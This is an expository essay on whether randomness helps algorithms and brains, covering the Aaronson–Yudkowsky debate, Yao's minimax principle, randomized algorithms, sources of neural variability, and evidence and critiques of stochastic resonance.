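Another commenter objected that Aaronson was comparing one program's worst case with the other's average, and that a deterministic program could also finish quickly on average. It can if the strings are random. But Aaronson's average is over the program's own random choices, so it holds for every string, including one designed to be difficult. He explained that theorists plan for the worst case because they do not presume to know which inputs a program will get. Yudkowsky replied that once you know the probabilities of the inputs, you should use them. Aaronson answered that knowing them is an enormous assumption.

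Difficult inputs can also turn up without an opponent. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item as a pivot, splitting the others into smaller and larger ones, and repeating this on each group. If the pivot is always the first item, a list of a million items that is already in order takes about 500 billion comparisons, because each split removes only the pivot. With random pivots, it takes about 25 million. Lists that are already in order are common, so programmers who used the first item would run into this problem often.

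*The Power of Noise* (2014), an essay that sides with Aaronson, credits the commenters Peter de Blanc and Wei Dai with a general version of this point. The worst input for a short program has a short description, "the input on which this program does worst", so if simple inputs are more likely than complicated ones, the worst input is much more likely than it would be if all inputs were equally likely. The essay adds that software components should work on any input, because if a component relies on its inputs having certain probabilities, so does every program that uses it.

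In practice, a pseudorandom generator can supply the random pivots. Yudkowsky had already noted in *Worse Than Random* that a decent one works as well as thermal noise on optimization problems. The dispute was about the algorithmic advantage of random choices, and neither side claimed that such problems require true randomness.

### Yao's minimax principle

Andrew Yao (1977) proved a theorem that explains how both sides could be right. Suppose someone hides a ball in one of 100 boxes. If we open the boxes in a fixed order, we may have to open all 100, because the ball may be in the last one. If we open them in a random order, we open 50.5 on average, wherever the ball is. And if the ball is equally likely to be in any box, every fixed order also takes 50.5 on average.

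Yao's principle says that these last two numbers are equal for any problem with finitely many inputs and finitely many deterministic algorithms. The best randomized algorithm has the same expected cost on its worst input as the best deterministic algorithm has on the hardest probability distribution of inputs:

min over R of max over x of E[cost(R, x)] = max over D of min over A of E[cost(A, x)]

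The lowest worst-case expected cost that a randomized algorithm can achieve equals the average cost of the best deterministic algorithm on the hardest distribution of inputs. An averaging argument proves that the first is at least as large as the second. For any randomized algorithm R and input distribution D, R's expected cost on its worst input is at least its average cost over D, which is at least the average cost of the best deterministic algorithm for D. Equality follows from a theorem about two-player games that John von Neumann proved in 1928, with the programmer choosing the algorithm and an opponent choosing the input.

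Random choices add nothing if the programmer knows the distribution of inputs and can fit the algorithm to it, as Yudkowsky assumed. Aaronson assumed instead that the programmer has to choose the algorithm first and that any input may follow, and then random choices can help enormously.

How much weight to give the worst case is partly a question about rational choice. Zollman imagines a traveller who knows only that the chance of a flight delay is between 20 and 70 per cent, and who wins a prize if she correctly guesses whether there will be a delay. Guessing "delay" guarantees her only a 20 per cent chance of winning, and guessing "no delay" only 30 per cent. Tossing a fair coin to decide gives her a 50 per cent chance whatever the true probability is, so a rule that maximizes the guaranteed chance selects the coin. Zollman objects that once the coin lands, the guarantee drops back to 20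 or 30 per cent, so she would want to toss it again.

### Too little memory to follow a fixed plan

Icard shows that randomness can help even when the probabilities are known, if the machine has very little memory. Suppose a coin lands heads either 99 per cent or 90 per cent of the time, and the two biases are equally likely. A machine observes the tosses one at a time and keeps a guess about which bias the coin has. It has only two memory states, one for each guess.

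The best deterministic machine guesses that the coin has a 99 per cent chance of heads until the first tails, and 90 per cent from then on. It is right about 68 per cent of the time after 100 tosses, 57 per cent after 200, and barely more than half the time after 500, because by then even the 99 per cent coin has almost certainly landed tails once. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover found around 1970 that the best randomized machine also switches to 90 per cent after a tails, but switches back to 99 per cent with probability about 0.03 after each heads. It is right about 77 per cent of the time, however long the tosses go on.

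The averaging argument fails here because fixing the seed would give the machine a list of instructions for each toss, and it would need extra memory to keep its place in the list. A pseudorandom generator would also need extra memory, for its internal state. A truly random source therefore has a real advantage, but a tiny one. A deterministic machine that counts 33 heads before it returns to the first guess is also right about 77 per cent of the time. It needs 34 states, which fit in six bits, and both brains and computers have more memory than that.

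Randomness saves more memory in another of Icard's examples. A restaurant owner wants to know how many different customers came in during a year, without keeping a list. The owner can use a random-looking rule that turns each name into a number between 0 and 1, and remember only the smallest number so far. A returning customer's name always gives the same number, so each customer counts once. With 4,000 different customers, the smallest number is typically around 1/4,000, so dividing 1 by it gives a rough estimate. Combining several such rules can improve the estimate. No deterministic method with so little memory comes close for every possible sequence of customers. But the owner can generate the rule from a short stored seed, and this will work unless the customers choose their names to defeat it.

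### Comparing two long files

Two people in different cities each have a file of n bits and want to know whether the files are identical. Without random bits, they have to exchange at least n bits to be certain. If they could always manage with fewer, there would be fewer possible conversations than the 2^n possible files. Some two different files, x and y, would then produce the same conversation, whether both people had x or both had y. That conversation would also take place if one person had x and the other had y, so they would wrongly conclude that their files matched.

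With random bits, two people can compare their n-bit files by sending only a number of bits proportional to log n. One person treats their file as a number, picks a random prime between 2^63 and 2^64, and sends the prime and the file's remainder when divided by it. The other person divides their own file by the same prime and compares the remainders. For a one-gigabyte file, or eight billion bits, the message is 16 bytes.

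If the files differ, the remainders agree only when the prime divides the difference between the two numbers. The difference has at most eight billion binary digits, so it has at most about 127 million prime factors of this size. There are about 2 × 10^17 primes to choose from, so the chance of picking one that fails to show that the files differ is less than one in a billion.

A pseudorandom generator can choose the prime, as long as whoever makes the files cannot predict which prime it will choose. Someone who knew the prime could add it to a file without changing the remainder.

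Minds rarely have to solve this problem. People compare faces, stories and plans, which usually differ in many places, so checking a few features is enough. If a brain did need short fingerprints of long patterns, a random set of connections formed once during development could compute them without further randomness.

### Choosing a leader among identical machines

A ring of identical computers, all running the same program and with no serial numbers, has to choose one of its members as leader. Dana Angluin (1980) proved that no deterministic program can guarantee a single leader. If the computers all start in the same state and work in step, each receives the same messages from its neighbours and moves to the same next state. They therefore remain identical after every step, and if one declares itself leader, they all do.

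Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh (1981) showed that machines in a ring can choose a leader by making random choices if they know the size of the ring. In a simple version for ten machines, each picks a random number from 1 to 10 and passes it around the ring. If only one machine has the highest number, it becomes the leader. Otherwise, the machines that tied pick again. The first round produces a leader about 57 per cent of the time, and the chance of still having a tie quickly becomes negligible with more rounds.

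A pseudorandom generator would not help if every machine had the same seed, because they would all pick the same numbers forever. Different seeds would work, but so would serial numbers, because the machines only need to differ from one another at the start.

A commenter on *Worse Than Random* described a similar problem for minds, in which many agents search for the same thing but can't communicate. Each should start in a random place to avoid repeating the others' work. Another commenter answered that each agent could calculate its starting place from something unique to it, such as its memories. Human beings always differ in this way, but exact copies of a computer program may not. Whoever starts the copies can give each one a different number.

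### The volume of a high-dimensional body

A convex body is a shape without dents, such as a ball or a cube. Suppose a program has to estimate the volume of a convex body in 100 dimensions and can learn about the body only by testing whether particular points lie inside it.

György Elekes (1986) showed why a deterministic program fails. Suppose every answer it gets is consistent with a ball of radius 1. The answers are also consistent with the smallest convex shape that contains all the points found to be inside. Elekes proved that balls of radius 1/2, one for each point, cover this shape. In 100 dimensions, each of these balls has about 1/10^30 of the large ball's volume, so even after 10^18 questions, the shape could have less than a trillionth of that volume. The program has to give the same estimate for both bodies, so it will be wrong by a factor of at least a million for one of them.

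Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan (1991) found a randomized algorithm that estimates the volume of a convex body as closely as desired in polynomial time. It starts with a small ball of known volume inside the body, then intersects the body with a series of larger balls to get nested shapes, each with at most twice the volume of the one before. For each shape, it picks random points and counts the fraction that fall in the previous shape. Dividing the volume of the first ball by all these fractions gives an estimate of the volume of the body.

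The algorithm finds its random points by taking a random walk on a fine grid. At each step the walk moves to a random neighbouring point, unless that point is outside the shape. After a polynomial number of steps, it is almost equally likely to be anywhere in the shape. The original algorithm needed around n^23 steps in n dimensions, and László Lovász and Santosh Vempala reduced this to about n^4 in 2003.

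A program that runs this algorithm with one fixed seed is deterministic, so some body will defeat it. But constructing that body requires knowing which points the program will ask about, and a body chosen independently of the seed would almost never defeat it. Elekes's argument also doesn't cover bodies that the program can examine in other ways, such as through a defining formula. If P = BPP, as most theorists believe, there should be a deterministic method for such bodies that takes at most polynomially longer.

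Minds face problems like this one, because weighing many uncertain things at once means averaging over a space with many dimensions. But a brain doesn't have to evaluate its own model of the world one point at a time, since the model is part of the brain.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is studying how far knowledge of a model's structure can replace random samples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a disaster that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating its probability by running the model on random inputs would take about 10^18 runs. Estimating each condition separately and multiplying the results takes about three million runs. ARC conjectures that every neural network has a short explanation of its structure that would let a method without sampling match the accuracy of sampling in the same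 amount of time.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a first success at estimating an MLP's average output over random inputs without running the network. An MLP is a simple neural network made of layers, and ARC's method calculates the estimate from the strengths of the connections. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. This supports Jaynes's view, but so far the method works only on networks with random connections, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder.

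### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player with a fixed rule loses every round to an opponent who knows the rule. If the player instead uses what game theorists call a mixed strategy, choosing heads at random with probability p, an opponent who knows p can hold that player's chance of winning to the smaller of p and 1 − p. The best guarantee is therefore 50 per cent, which the player gets by choosing each side with probability 1/2.

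The best mixture can be uneven. Suppose a footballer taking a penalty scores 50 per cent of the time by shooting left when the goalkeeper dives left, 70 per cent by shooting right when the goalkeeper dives right, and 90 per cent whenever the goalkeeper goes the wrong way. Always shooting right guarantees only 70 per cent, and always shooting left only 50 per cent. Shooting left a third of the time, at random, guarantees about 77 per cent, whichever way the goalkeeper dives. If the goalkeeper also dives left a third of the time, at random, neither player can do better by changing strategy, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies, whereas some games, such as matching pennies, have none without them.

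Yudkowsky accepted that random play makes sense against a cleverer opponent, but noted that it only limits the damage. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random wins a third of the rounds, however badly the opponent plays. Icard adds that if you think your opponent is even slightly more likely to play rock than paper or scissors, always playing paper is better than any mixture. But you have to depart from random play to exploit an opponent's habits, and a better player can then exploit your new pattern. *The Power of Noise* points out that this matters against any better player, not only a superintelligence.

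A pseudorandom generator will do as well as true randomness here if the opponent cannot work out its state. The toy generator that repeats after sixteen steps would fail, because an opponent who saw one of its numbers could calculate all the rest. As in the online card room, true randomness would be better than a cryptographic generator only against an opponent who could break the generator or steal its seed.

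Minds often face situations like this one. Predators and prey, fighters, card players and negotiators all gain by being hard to predict, and there is evidence that some animals behave unpredictably when it helps them. Their opponents are other animals, which must make predictions in seconds from a few past encounters. A brain needs much less than true randomness to defeat them, and a computer needs very little computation to produce choices that no animal could predict.

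## How much of the brain's variability is random

An animal that needs to be unpredictable could rely on thermal noise in its cells, chaos in its networks of neurons, or details of its recent past that rivals can't observe. In an experiment, all three appear as neural variability, meaning different responses to the same stimulus across trials. Only the thermal noise is truly random, so high variability doesn't necessarily mean that a brain is highly random.

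### Ion channels that open by chance

A neuron sends signals as spikes, brief reversals of the voltage across its outer membrane that travel along a fibre called the axon. The currents in a spike flow through ion channels, proteins that form pores in the membrane and flip between open and closed shapes. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* explains that the thermal motion of molecules triggers each flip, which takes less than a microsecond. The voltage affects the probability that a channel will open but doesn't determine exactly when it opens.

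How much this randomness matters depends on the number of channels. If each one is open a tenth of the time, a patch of membrane with a million channels has about 100,000 open at any moment, give or take 300, while a patch with 100 channels has ten open, give or take three. The squid's giant axon, which can be a millimetre wide, has so many channels that it behaves almost deterministically. But most axons linking nearby neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are about 0.3 micrometres wide. In simulations of axons thinner than this, a single channel that opens by chance can start a spike without any input. Below about 0.1 micrometres, which is about the width of the thinnest axons in nature, false spikes would be so frequent that the axon could not carry a message.

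Channel noise also shifts the timing of genuine spikes, by about a millisecond at the end of a long, thin axon. It rarely stops them. In the same kind of simulation, fewer than 3 per cent of spikes fail to arrive, even in very thin axons.

### Synapses that often release nothing

Much more goes wrong at the synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next. When a spike arrives, the axon may release a packet of about 2,000 transmitter molecules, which change the voltage of the receiving neuron. In 1994, Allen and Stevens measured how often spikes trigger a release in slices of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. They used a stimulus so weak that it activated only one or a few synapses on the recorded neuron. More than half of the spikes produced no response.

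Allen and Stevens checked whether the stimulus sometimes failed to start a spike, whether spikes died out where the axon branched, and whether the slices were too cold. None of these made a significant difference, so they concluded that the synapses themselves were releasing transmitter by chance.

Other estimates vary with the type of synapse and the conditions. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* puts the failure rate at about half for most synapses, while *Astrocytes Optimize the Synaptic Transmission of Information* uses a release probability of about 0.2, a reported average for the hippocampus. Ermolyuk, Alder and colleagues (2012) note in *Independent Regulation of Basal Neurotransmitter Release Efficacy* that the probability varies widely even among synapses on the same axon.

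Two neurons often connect at several release sites, which makes a complete failure less likely. But *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* reports that all the sites fail together about 30 to 40 per cent of the time, even when there are ten. If ten sites are independent and equally reliable, each must release transmitter on only about one spike in ten. The paper's title suggests that unreliable synapses may save energy.

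Part of the variation in neurotransmitter release is predictable, because the release probability depends on recent activity and the amount of calcium in the axon's ending. But for a given probability, whether a synapse releases a packet on a particular spike depends on the thermal motion of a small number of molecules. A neuron can reduce the effect by averaging over many synapses. If 100 independent synapses each release with probability 0.2, the number that do so is 20, give or take 4. With 10,000 synapses it is 2,000, give or take 40.

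### Neurons that keep time

A neuron can turn its input into spikes very reliably. In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) blocked the synapses in slices of rat cortex with drugs and injected current directly into single neurons. When they repeated a constant current lasting 0.9 seconds, the first spike came at nearly the same time on every trial, but the time of the last spike varied with a standard deviation of 31 milliseconds. When they repeated a current that fluctuated as natural input does, nearly all the spikes fell into clusters across trials, with a standard deviation of less than one millisecond.

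A neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Under a constant current the voltage rises slowly, so a little noise greatly changes when it reaches the threshold. If the voltage is rising by 0.1 millivolts per millisecond, half a millivolt of noise shifts the spike by five milliseconds. At 5 millivolts per millisecond, the same noise shifts it by a tenth of a millisecond. Timing errors also add up under a constant current, because each interval starts from the previous spike.

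Neurons in a living brain receive fluctuating input, so the spike mechanism probably adds little to their variability. Mainen and Sejnowski pointed out that they had tested only the spike mechanism, not the synapses.

### What one extra spike does

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons in living rats, in the part of the cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. They estimated that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. If each of those did the same, there would be 17 million extra spikes after five rounds, about half the number of neurons in a rat's cortex. Activity does not grow like this because some of the extra spikes occur in inhibitory neurons, which prevent spikes elsewhere. But the pattern of spikes soon differs from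 what it would have been.

London and colleagues calculated from this amplification that a neuron's voltage must fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus, a good part of the 10 to 20 millivolts that typically separate a resting neuron from its firing threshold. They concluded that the brain cannot rely on the exact timing of ordinary spikes and must use either large, sudden volleys of input, which they rarely saw, or the rate at which neurons fire.

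London and colleagues call these fluctuations pure noise because they carry no information. They would also carry none if they came from chaos, so the result does not show how much of the disturbance began with a thermal event. A few spikes can also matter to the animal. According to *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks*, rodents can detect a rapid burst that an experimenter triggers in a single neuron in the whisker area.

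### Irregular firing without any noise

Neurons in the cortex often fire about as irregularly as a Geiger counter clicks. This is puzzling because each neuron adds up signals from thousands of others, so the irregularities should average out. Shadlen and Newsome (1995) proposed that excitatory and inhibitory signals rise and fall together and nearly cancel, so the neuron's voltage wanders up and down until it happens to reach the firing threshold.

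Suppose a neuron receives about 1,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory signals in a short period, all equally strong, and needs 50 more excitatory than inhibitory ones to fire. If the signals arrive at random, the two totals typically differ by about 45, in either direction. The neuron therefore fires occasionally and at irregular times. Without inhibition, it would receive twenty times the excitation it needs to fire.

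This explanation assumes that the incoming signals are already irregular. Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky (1996) showed that a network can produce the irregularity by itself. Their model neurons are switches that turn on when their total input passes a threshold. The wiring is random, but the network is deterministic once wired. Excitation and inhibition balance without fine adjustment, because extra excitation also makes the inhibitory neurons more active. Each neuron then responds to the small difference between its large excitatory and inhibitory inputs, so changing one input can change whether it fires, which changes the input to other neurons. This makes the network chaotic, so its firing looks random, and two copies that start with only a few neurons in different states soon have completely different activity.

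Researchers have not settled whether the cortex works this way. Hennequin, Ahmadian and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex*, account for patterns of cortical variability with stable dynamics, in which activity returns towards a state set by the stimulus after a disturbance. Fluctuations in a stable network die out unless something keeps supplying them, so noise would have to play a larger part than in a chaotic one.

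Researchers can run a simulated network twice from exactly the same state, which they can't do with an animal. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues simulated a piece of rat cortex in detail, including its main sources of noise. The random release of transmitter was a critical source of variability, which the network's chaotic dynamics quickly amplified. Yet weak signals from the thalamus, which relays input from the senses, could briefly overcome the chaos and produce reliable spike times. Thermal noise and chaos are therefore compatible explanations of variability, since thermal events can start differences that chaos then enlarges.

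The simulation ran on a digital computer, so a pseudorandom generator decided which synapses released transmitter. This was enough to reproduce the irregular activity.

### Signals that look like noise

Some of the variability isn't noise. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* argues that scientists can call a response noisy only relative to what they think the neuron is for, and that "unexplained variability" would usually be a better term. For example, if a neuron in the visual cortex also takes part in mental imagery, an experimenter who controls only what the eyes see would treat the spikes from that imagery as noise.

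Neurons can appear much less random when researchers measure the input that drives them. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from neurons in the whisker area of mice while tracking exactly when the whiskers touched an object. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came within milliseconds of a touch, and the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible. Some variation is unavoidable because a neuron cannot fire half a spike. If a neuron averages half a spike per touch, its variance is lowest, at 0.25, when it fires one spike on half of the touches and none on the rest. If it fired at random, as a Poisson process, the variance would be 0.5.

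Body movements account for much of the variability elsewhere. In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) trained mice to show where a series of clicks or flashes came from by licking a spout on the left or right. During the task, the team imaged activity across the upper surface of the cortex and filmed the animals' faces and bodies. They then built a model that predicted the activity from task events and movements, and tested it on data not used to build it.

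The full model explained 41 per cent of the variance. Movements that the task did not require, such as whisking, explained 38 per cent on their own, and task events explained 18 per cent. These figures overlap because mice often move at particular points in a trial. Removing the unrequired movements from the model lowered the explained variance by 18 percentage points, while removing the task events lowered it by 3. For more than 13,000 single neurons, the full model explained 37 per cent, the unrequired movements 33 per cent and the task 12 per cent.

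Tests on control mice with a fluorescent protein that does not respond to neural activity showed that the result was not due to false signals from movement shifting the image. *Movement and Performance Explain Widespread Cortical Activity in a Visual Detection Task* (2020) reports a similar result for another task, in which factors including movement, choice and arousal explained 33 to 55 per cent of the variance.

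The variability that movement does not explain may still be a signal. One test is to divide the neurons into two groups and look for patterns of activity in one group that match patterns in the other. Random failures at separate synapses would not produce such matches. In recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, the two groups share two thirds of the variance in the 128 strongest patterns, even when the mice are looking at nothing. Facial movements predict only about a third of this shared variance. The rest of it may reflect thirst, attention, movements that the camera missed, or chaotic activity that spreads through both groups.

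Later work has extended these measurements to other areas and timescales. *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* reports that in this frontal area, which is involved in decisions, task events, posture and movement together predicted 33 per cent of the variance in neurons' activity on average, and more than 85 per cent for some neurons. In *Behavior Differentially Shapes Spontaneous Cortical Network Dynamics Across Frequencies*, Meyer-Baese, Jaeger and Keilholz (2026) imaged voltage across the cortex of awake mice and found that behaviour affected how long slow patterns of activity lasted. Fast activity kept a stable structure, but behaviour changed how often its different states appeared. They did not estimate how much of the variance was noise.

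Subtracting these percentages from 100 does not give the share of variability that is random. The 63 per cent that Musall and colleagues left unexplained in single neurons includes imaging errors and any effects that a linear model cannot capture, as well as chaos and thermal noise. The explained part might also include randomness. If a chance event in the brain made a mouse twitch, the twitch would explain activity in many areas even though its cause was random.

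### Mistakes that look like noise

Behaviour can also vary because the brain makes a wrong assumption. *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a politician who gets weekly approval ratings from two polling companies, one that asks 900 people and one that asks 100. If the true rating stays at 60 per cent, the best combination gives the larger poll nine times the weight and is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points. A politician who wrongly assumes that the polls are the same size will take a simple average, which is typically off by about 2.6 points, so the estimates vary more from week to week even though the politician has added no randomness.

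Beck and colleagues then simulated two detectors of the tilt of a striped pattern in slightly noisy images. One detector looked for stripes of the right width, and the other looked for stripes half as wide. On average they gave the same response, but the standard deviation of the second was 54 times as large, so the wrong assumption about width caused more than 98 per cent of its variability. Neither detector would have varied without noise in the images, so the wrong assumption added variability by amplifying that small amount of noise.

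In another simulation, a network located an object by combining sight and sound. Its neurons fired partly at random, but with enough neurons this randomness averaged out and barely affected the answer. But if the network gave too much weight to the less reliable sense, adding neurons did not help. Beck and colleagues argue that such mistakes are probably the main source of variable behaviour in complex tasks such as recognizing objects, because the exact calculation is too difficult for any brain.

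Their case rests on theory and simulation, and experimental evidence supports it only in part. The Drugowitsch Lab (2016) reports that most of the variability in people's choices came from how they combined evidence, not from noise in the senses or randomness in choosing an action. But the experiment traced about two thirds of the loss from imperfect combining to imprecise calculation, and only the rest to consistent departures from the best method. Showing people the same evidence twice helps separate the two, since a consistent mistake will usually produce the same answer both times. The imprecision could come from thermal noise or chaos, or from sampling, in which the brain draws random examples from a range of possibilities.

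### How much true randomness the brain needs

Synapses generate a large amount of true randomness. Suppose a human brain has 10^14 synapses, each of which receives one spike per second and releases transmitter with probability 0.2. Each spike then produces about 0.7 random bits, less than the one bit from a fair coin toss because the outcome is easier to predict. The total is about 70 trillion bits per second.

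Very little of this randomness has to affect behaviour. The 10,000 synapses in the earlier example produce about 7,000 random bits when each receives a spike, but their total signal varies by only about 2 per cent. Where neurons do not average the noise away, a chaotic network can turn a single random release of neurotransmitter into a different pattern of spikes. But the network would fire irregularly even without random releases, and the evidence above gives no reason to think that the brain works better because they are truly random.

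A computer model could get the same irregularity from a 256-bit seed, about as much randomness as 360 synaptic events provide. True randomness is unavoidable in the brain at the scale of single ion channels and synapses, but no measurements so far have shown that networks or behaviour depend on it. Noise might still be useful at those larger scales, whatever its source.

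## Stochastic resonance: noise that helps detect weak signals

Stochastic resonance is the best-known proposal for how noise could help a brain. It occurs when a moderate amount of noise improves a system's response to a weak signal. This can happen only in a nonlinear system, one whose output is not proportional to its input. Neurons are nonlinear because of their firing threshold.

### A threshold that is too high

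Suppose a detector fires whenever its input exceeds 1, and the input is 0.8 when there is a signal and 0 when there is not. Without noise, the detector never fires. With random noise that follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, it can. When there is a signal, the noise only has to exceed 0.2, which happens about 31 per cent of the time. When there is no signal, the noise has to exceed 1, which happens about 0.6 per cent of the time. The detector still misses most signals, but it rarely fires without one.

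Much stronger noise makes the detector nearly useless again. With a standard deviation of 5, it fires 48 per cent of the time with a signal and 42 per cent without one. The last column of this table gives an observer's accuracy if half the trials contain a signal and the observer reports one whenever the detector fires.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Fires with a signal | Fires without a signal | Correct reports |
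|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 0.6% | 65% |
| 0.55 | 36% | 3% | 66% |
| 1 | 42% | 16% | 63% |
| 5 | 48% | 42% | 53% |

Accuracy plotted against noise forms an upside-down U that peaks near 0.55. The word "resonance" refers to this peak, by analogy with a wine glass that rings loudest at one pitch.

Noise helps more when the signal lasts. If the detector takes 100 readings, each with fresh noise of standard deviation 0.4, it will fire on average about 31 times with the signal and less than once without it. The count also shows how strong the signal is, since an input of 0.6 would make the detector fire only about 16 times. Audio engineers use the same technique, called dithering, when they add a little noise to a recording before rounding it to a limited set of digital values. McDonnell and Abbott (2009), in *What Is Stochastic Resonance?*, count dithering as stochastic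 resonance because they use the term for any benefit of noise in signal processing.

### A particle between two valleys

The physicist Roberto Benzi introduced the term "stochastic resonance" in 1980 to explain the ice ages, which have recently occurred roughly every 100,000 years. A small, regular change in the Earth's orbit has a similar period, but its effect on sunlight seems too weak to cause ice ages by itself. Benzi and his colleagues proposed in 1981 that the climate has two stable states, and that random variation helps the orbital change push it from one to the other. McDonnell and Abbott report that scientists still disagree about whether this explains the ice ages.

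*On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* describes the standard model of stochastic resonance, a particle that can rest in either of two valleys, at −1 and +1, with a hill between them. A weak, regular push tilts the landscape back and forth. The push alone cannot move the particle over the hill, but random kicks sometimes do, more often when the push has made the hill easier to climb. The particle hardly ever crosses if the kicks are too weak, and it crosses constantly, regardless of the push, if they are too strong. With moderate kicks, it tends to cross in time with the push.

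In 1989 Bruce McNamara and Kurt Wiesenfeld derived a formula for the signal-to-noise ratio of the particle's movements, which compares the part that follows the push with the random part. For a hill of height 1/4 and a weak, slow push of strength A, it is

SNR ≈ A² / (√2 × D²) × e^(−1/(4D))

where D measures the strength of the kicks. The exponential term is tiny when D is small, because the particle is stuck in one valley. The D² makes the ratio fall when D is large, because the kicks drown out the push. The ratio is highest when D is 1/8, half the height of the hill. It is about 25 times lower if D is a quarter of that, and about 3.6 times lower if D is four times as large.

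### Crayfish, paddlefish and fingertips

John Douglass, Lon Wilkens and colleagues (1993) found stochastic resonance in the living cells that sense water movement in a crayfish's tail. *Stochastic Resonance in Organic Electronic Devices*, a review, reports that when they gave the cells a weak signal, adding noise raised the signal-to-noise ratio of the cells' spikes. McDonnell and Abbott point out that both the signal and the noise came from outside the animal. The experiment shows that the cells have the kind of nonlinearity stochastic resonance requires, but not that crayfish benefit from the noise in their own cells.

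Pantazelou, Dames and colleagues (1995), in *Temperature Dependence and the Role of Internal Noise in Signal Transduction Efficiency*, tried to answer this by warming the cells to change their internal noise. The noise and the signal-to-noise ratio rose together up to a certain temperature, then both fell. This fits the idea that internal noise helps, but it does not show that too much noise does harm, which is the other half of the upside-down U. Warming also changes much else in a cell, including how fast its ion channels open and close.

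Russell, Wilkens and Moss (1999), in *Use of behavioural stochastic resonance by paddlefish for feeding*, tested whether noise helps the whole animal. Paddlefish catch plankton in muddy rivers by sensing its weak electric fields with tens of thousands of receptors on their long snouts. The researchers put four young fish, one at a time, in a stream of water and switched a random electric field on and off every eight minutes. Assistants who did not know the purpose of the experiment then used video to measure where the prey was in each of 4,891 strikes.

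At the best noise level, the variance of the vertical distance between fish and prey was about 1.6 times its value without noise, so the fish reached roughly a quarter further up and down. Noise ten or more times stronger shrank their range, and noise a hundred times stronger almost stopped them feeding. However, the group did not catch significantly more plankton at any noise level. Two of the four fish caught about 50 per cent more at the best level, and the other two caught about the same. The wider range is good evidence of stochastic resonance, but it is uncertain whether it helps the fish feed.

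Swarms of plankton produce electrical noise, so paddlefish could experience stochastic resonance in a river. The noise would come from their prey, not from their own nervous systems.

James Collins, Thomas Imhoff and Peter Grigg (1996) reported a similar effect in human touch. People were better at detecting fingertip presses too light to feel reliably when the researchers added a moderate amount of noise. In a follow-up, noise made it harder to detect presses that people could already feel. Gong, Matthews and Qian (2002), in *A model for stochastic resonance-type behavior in sensory perception*, reproduced both results with a simple model from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. The improvement stayed within the upper limit that their model predicts.

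The detector in the table has a limit of this kind, at 75 per cent correct. When the signal is below the threshold, the detector fires on fewer than half of the signal trials, because the noise is negative as often as it is positive. Even if it never fired on trials without a signal, the observer would be right on all of those trials but on at most half of the signal trials.

Experiments on touch can also exaggerate the benefit. *Spatially coincident vibrotactile noise improves subthreshold stimulus detection* tested 13 people at five noise levels and treated each person's best level as optimal. If noise had no effect and a person who was right half the time did 25 trials at each level, the best of the five scores would average about 62 per cent by luck. Only fresh trials at the chosen level can show whether the benefit is real. In a hearing test with 11 people, the effect was so small that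 statistical fluctuations largely hid it.

### Lowering the threshold instead

The detector in the first example would do better with a lower threshold than with any amount of noise. With a threshold of 0.4, halfway between the two inputs, it would always fire when there was a signal and never otherwise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 would then cut its accuracy from 100 to 84 per cent. The noise helped earlier only because the threshold was too high, which is the kind of hidden fault that Yudkowsky suspected in noisy neural networks.

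Michael DeWeese and William Bialek (1995) made this point about model neurons, in which noise stops helping once the threshold suits the signal. Jakob Tougaard (2000) made the same point using d′, a standard measure of how easy a signal is to detect. This measure is the difference between the average inputs with and without the signal, divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so more noise always lowers it. In the example, d′ is 2 (0.8/0.4) with moderate noise and 0.16 with strong noise. Tougaard concluded that noise can raise the percentage of correct answers only when the observer's criterion for reporting a signal is badly placed.

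More generally, the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a system's output cannot carry more information about the signal than its input did, even if the system uses extra random numbers. An input of 0.8 or 0 already shows whether there is a signal. A threshold of 1 discards that information, and adding noise before the threshold preserves some of it.

Chen, Varshney and colleagues (2007), in *Theory of the Stochastic Resonance Effect in Signal Detection*, worked out when noise can improve a detector that can't be altered, for instance by moving its threshold. The best noise is a random choice between no more than two fixed values. In the example, a single value is enough, so the best noise isn't random. Adding 0.6 to every input has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.4.

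Human senses may not have hard thresholds. Perez, Donoso and Medina (2010), in *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, tested people with vibrations supposedly too weak to feel, and asked for a second choice as well as a first. The second choices were right more often than chance, so some information about a vibration reaches the brain even when a person does not report feeling it. This supports Tougaard's view that the supposed threshold depends partly on how much evidence people want before they say yes.

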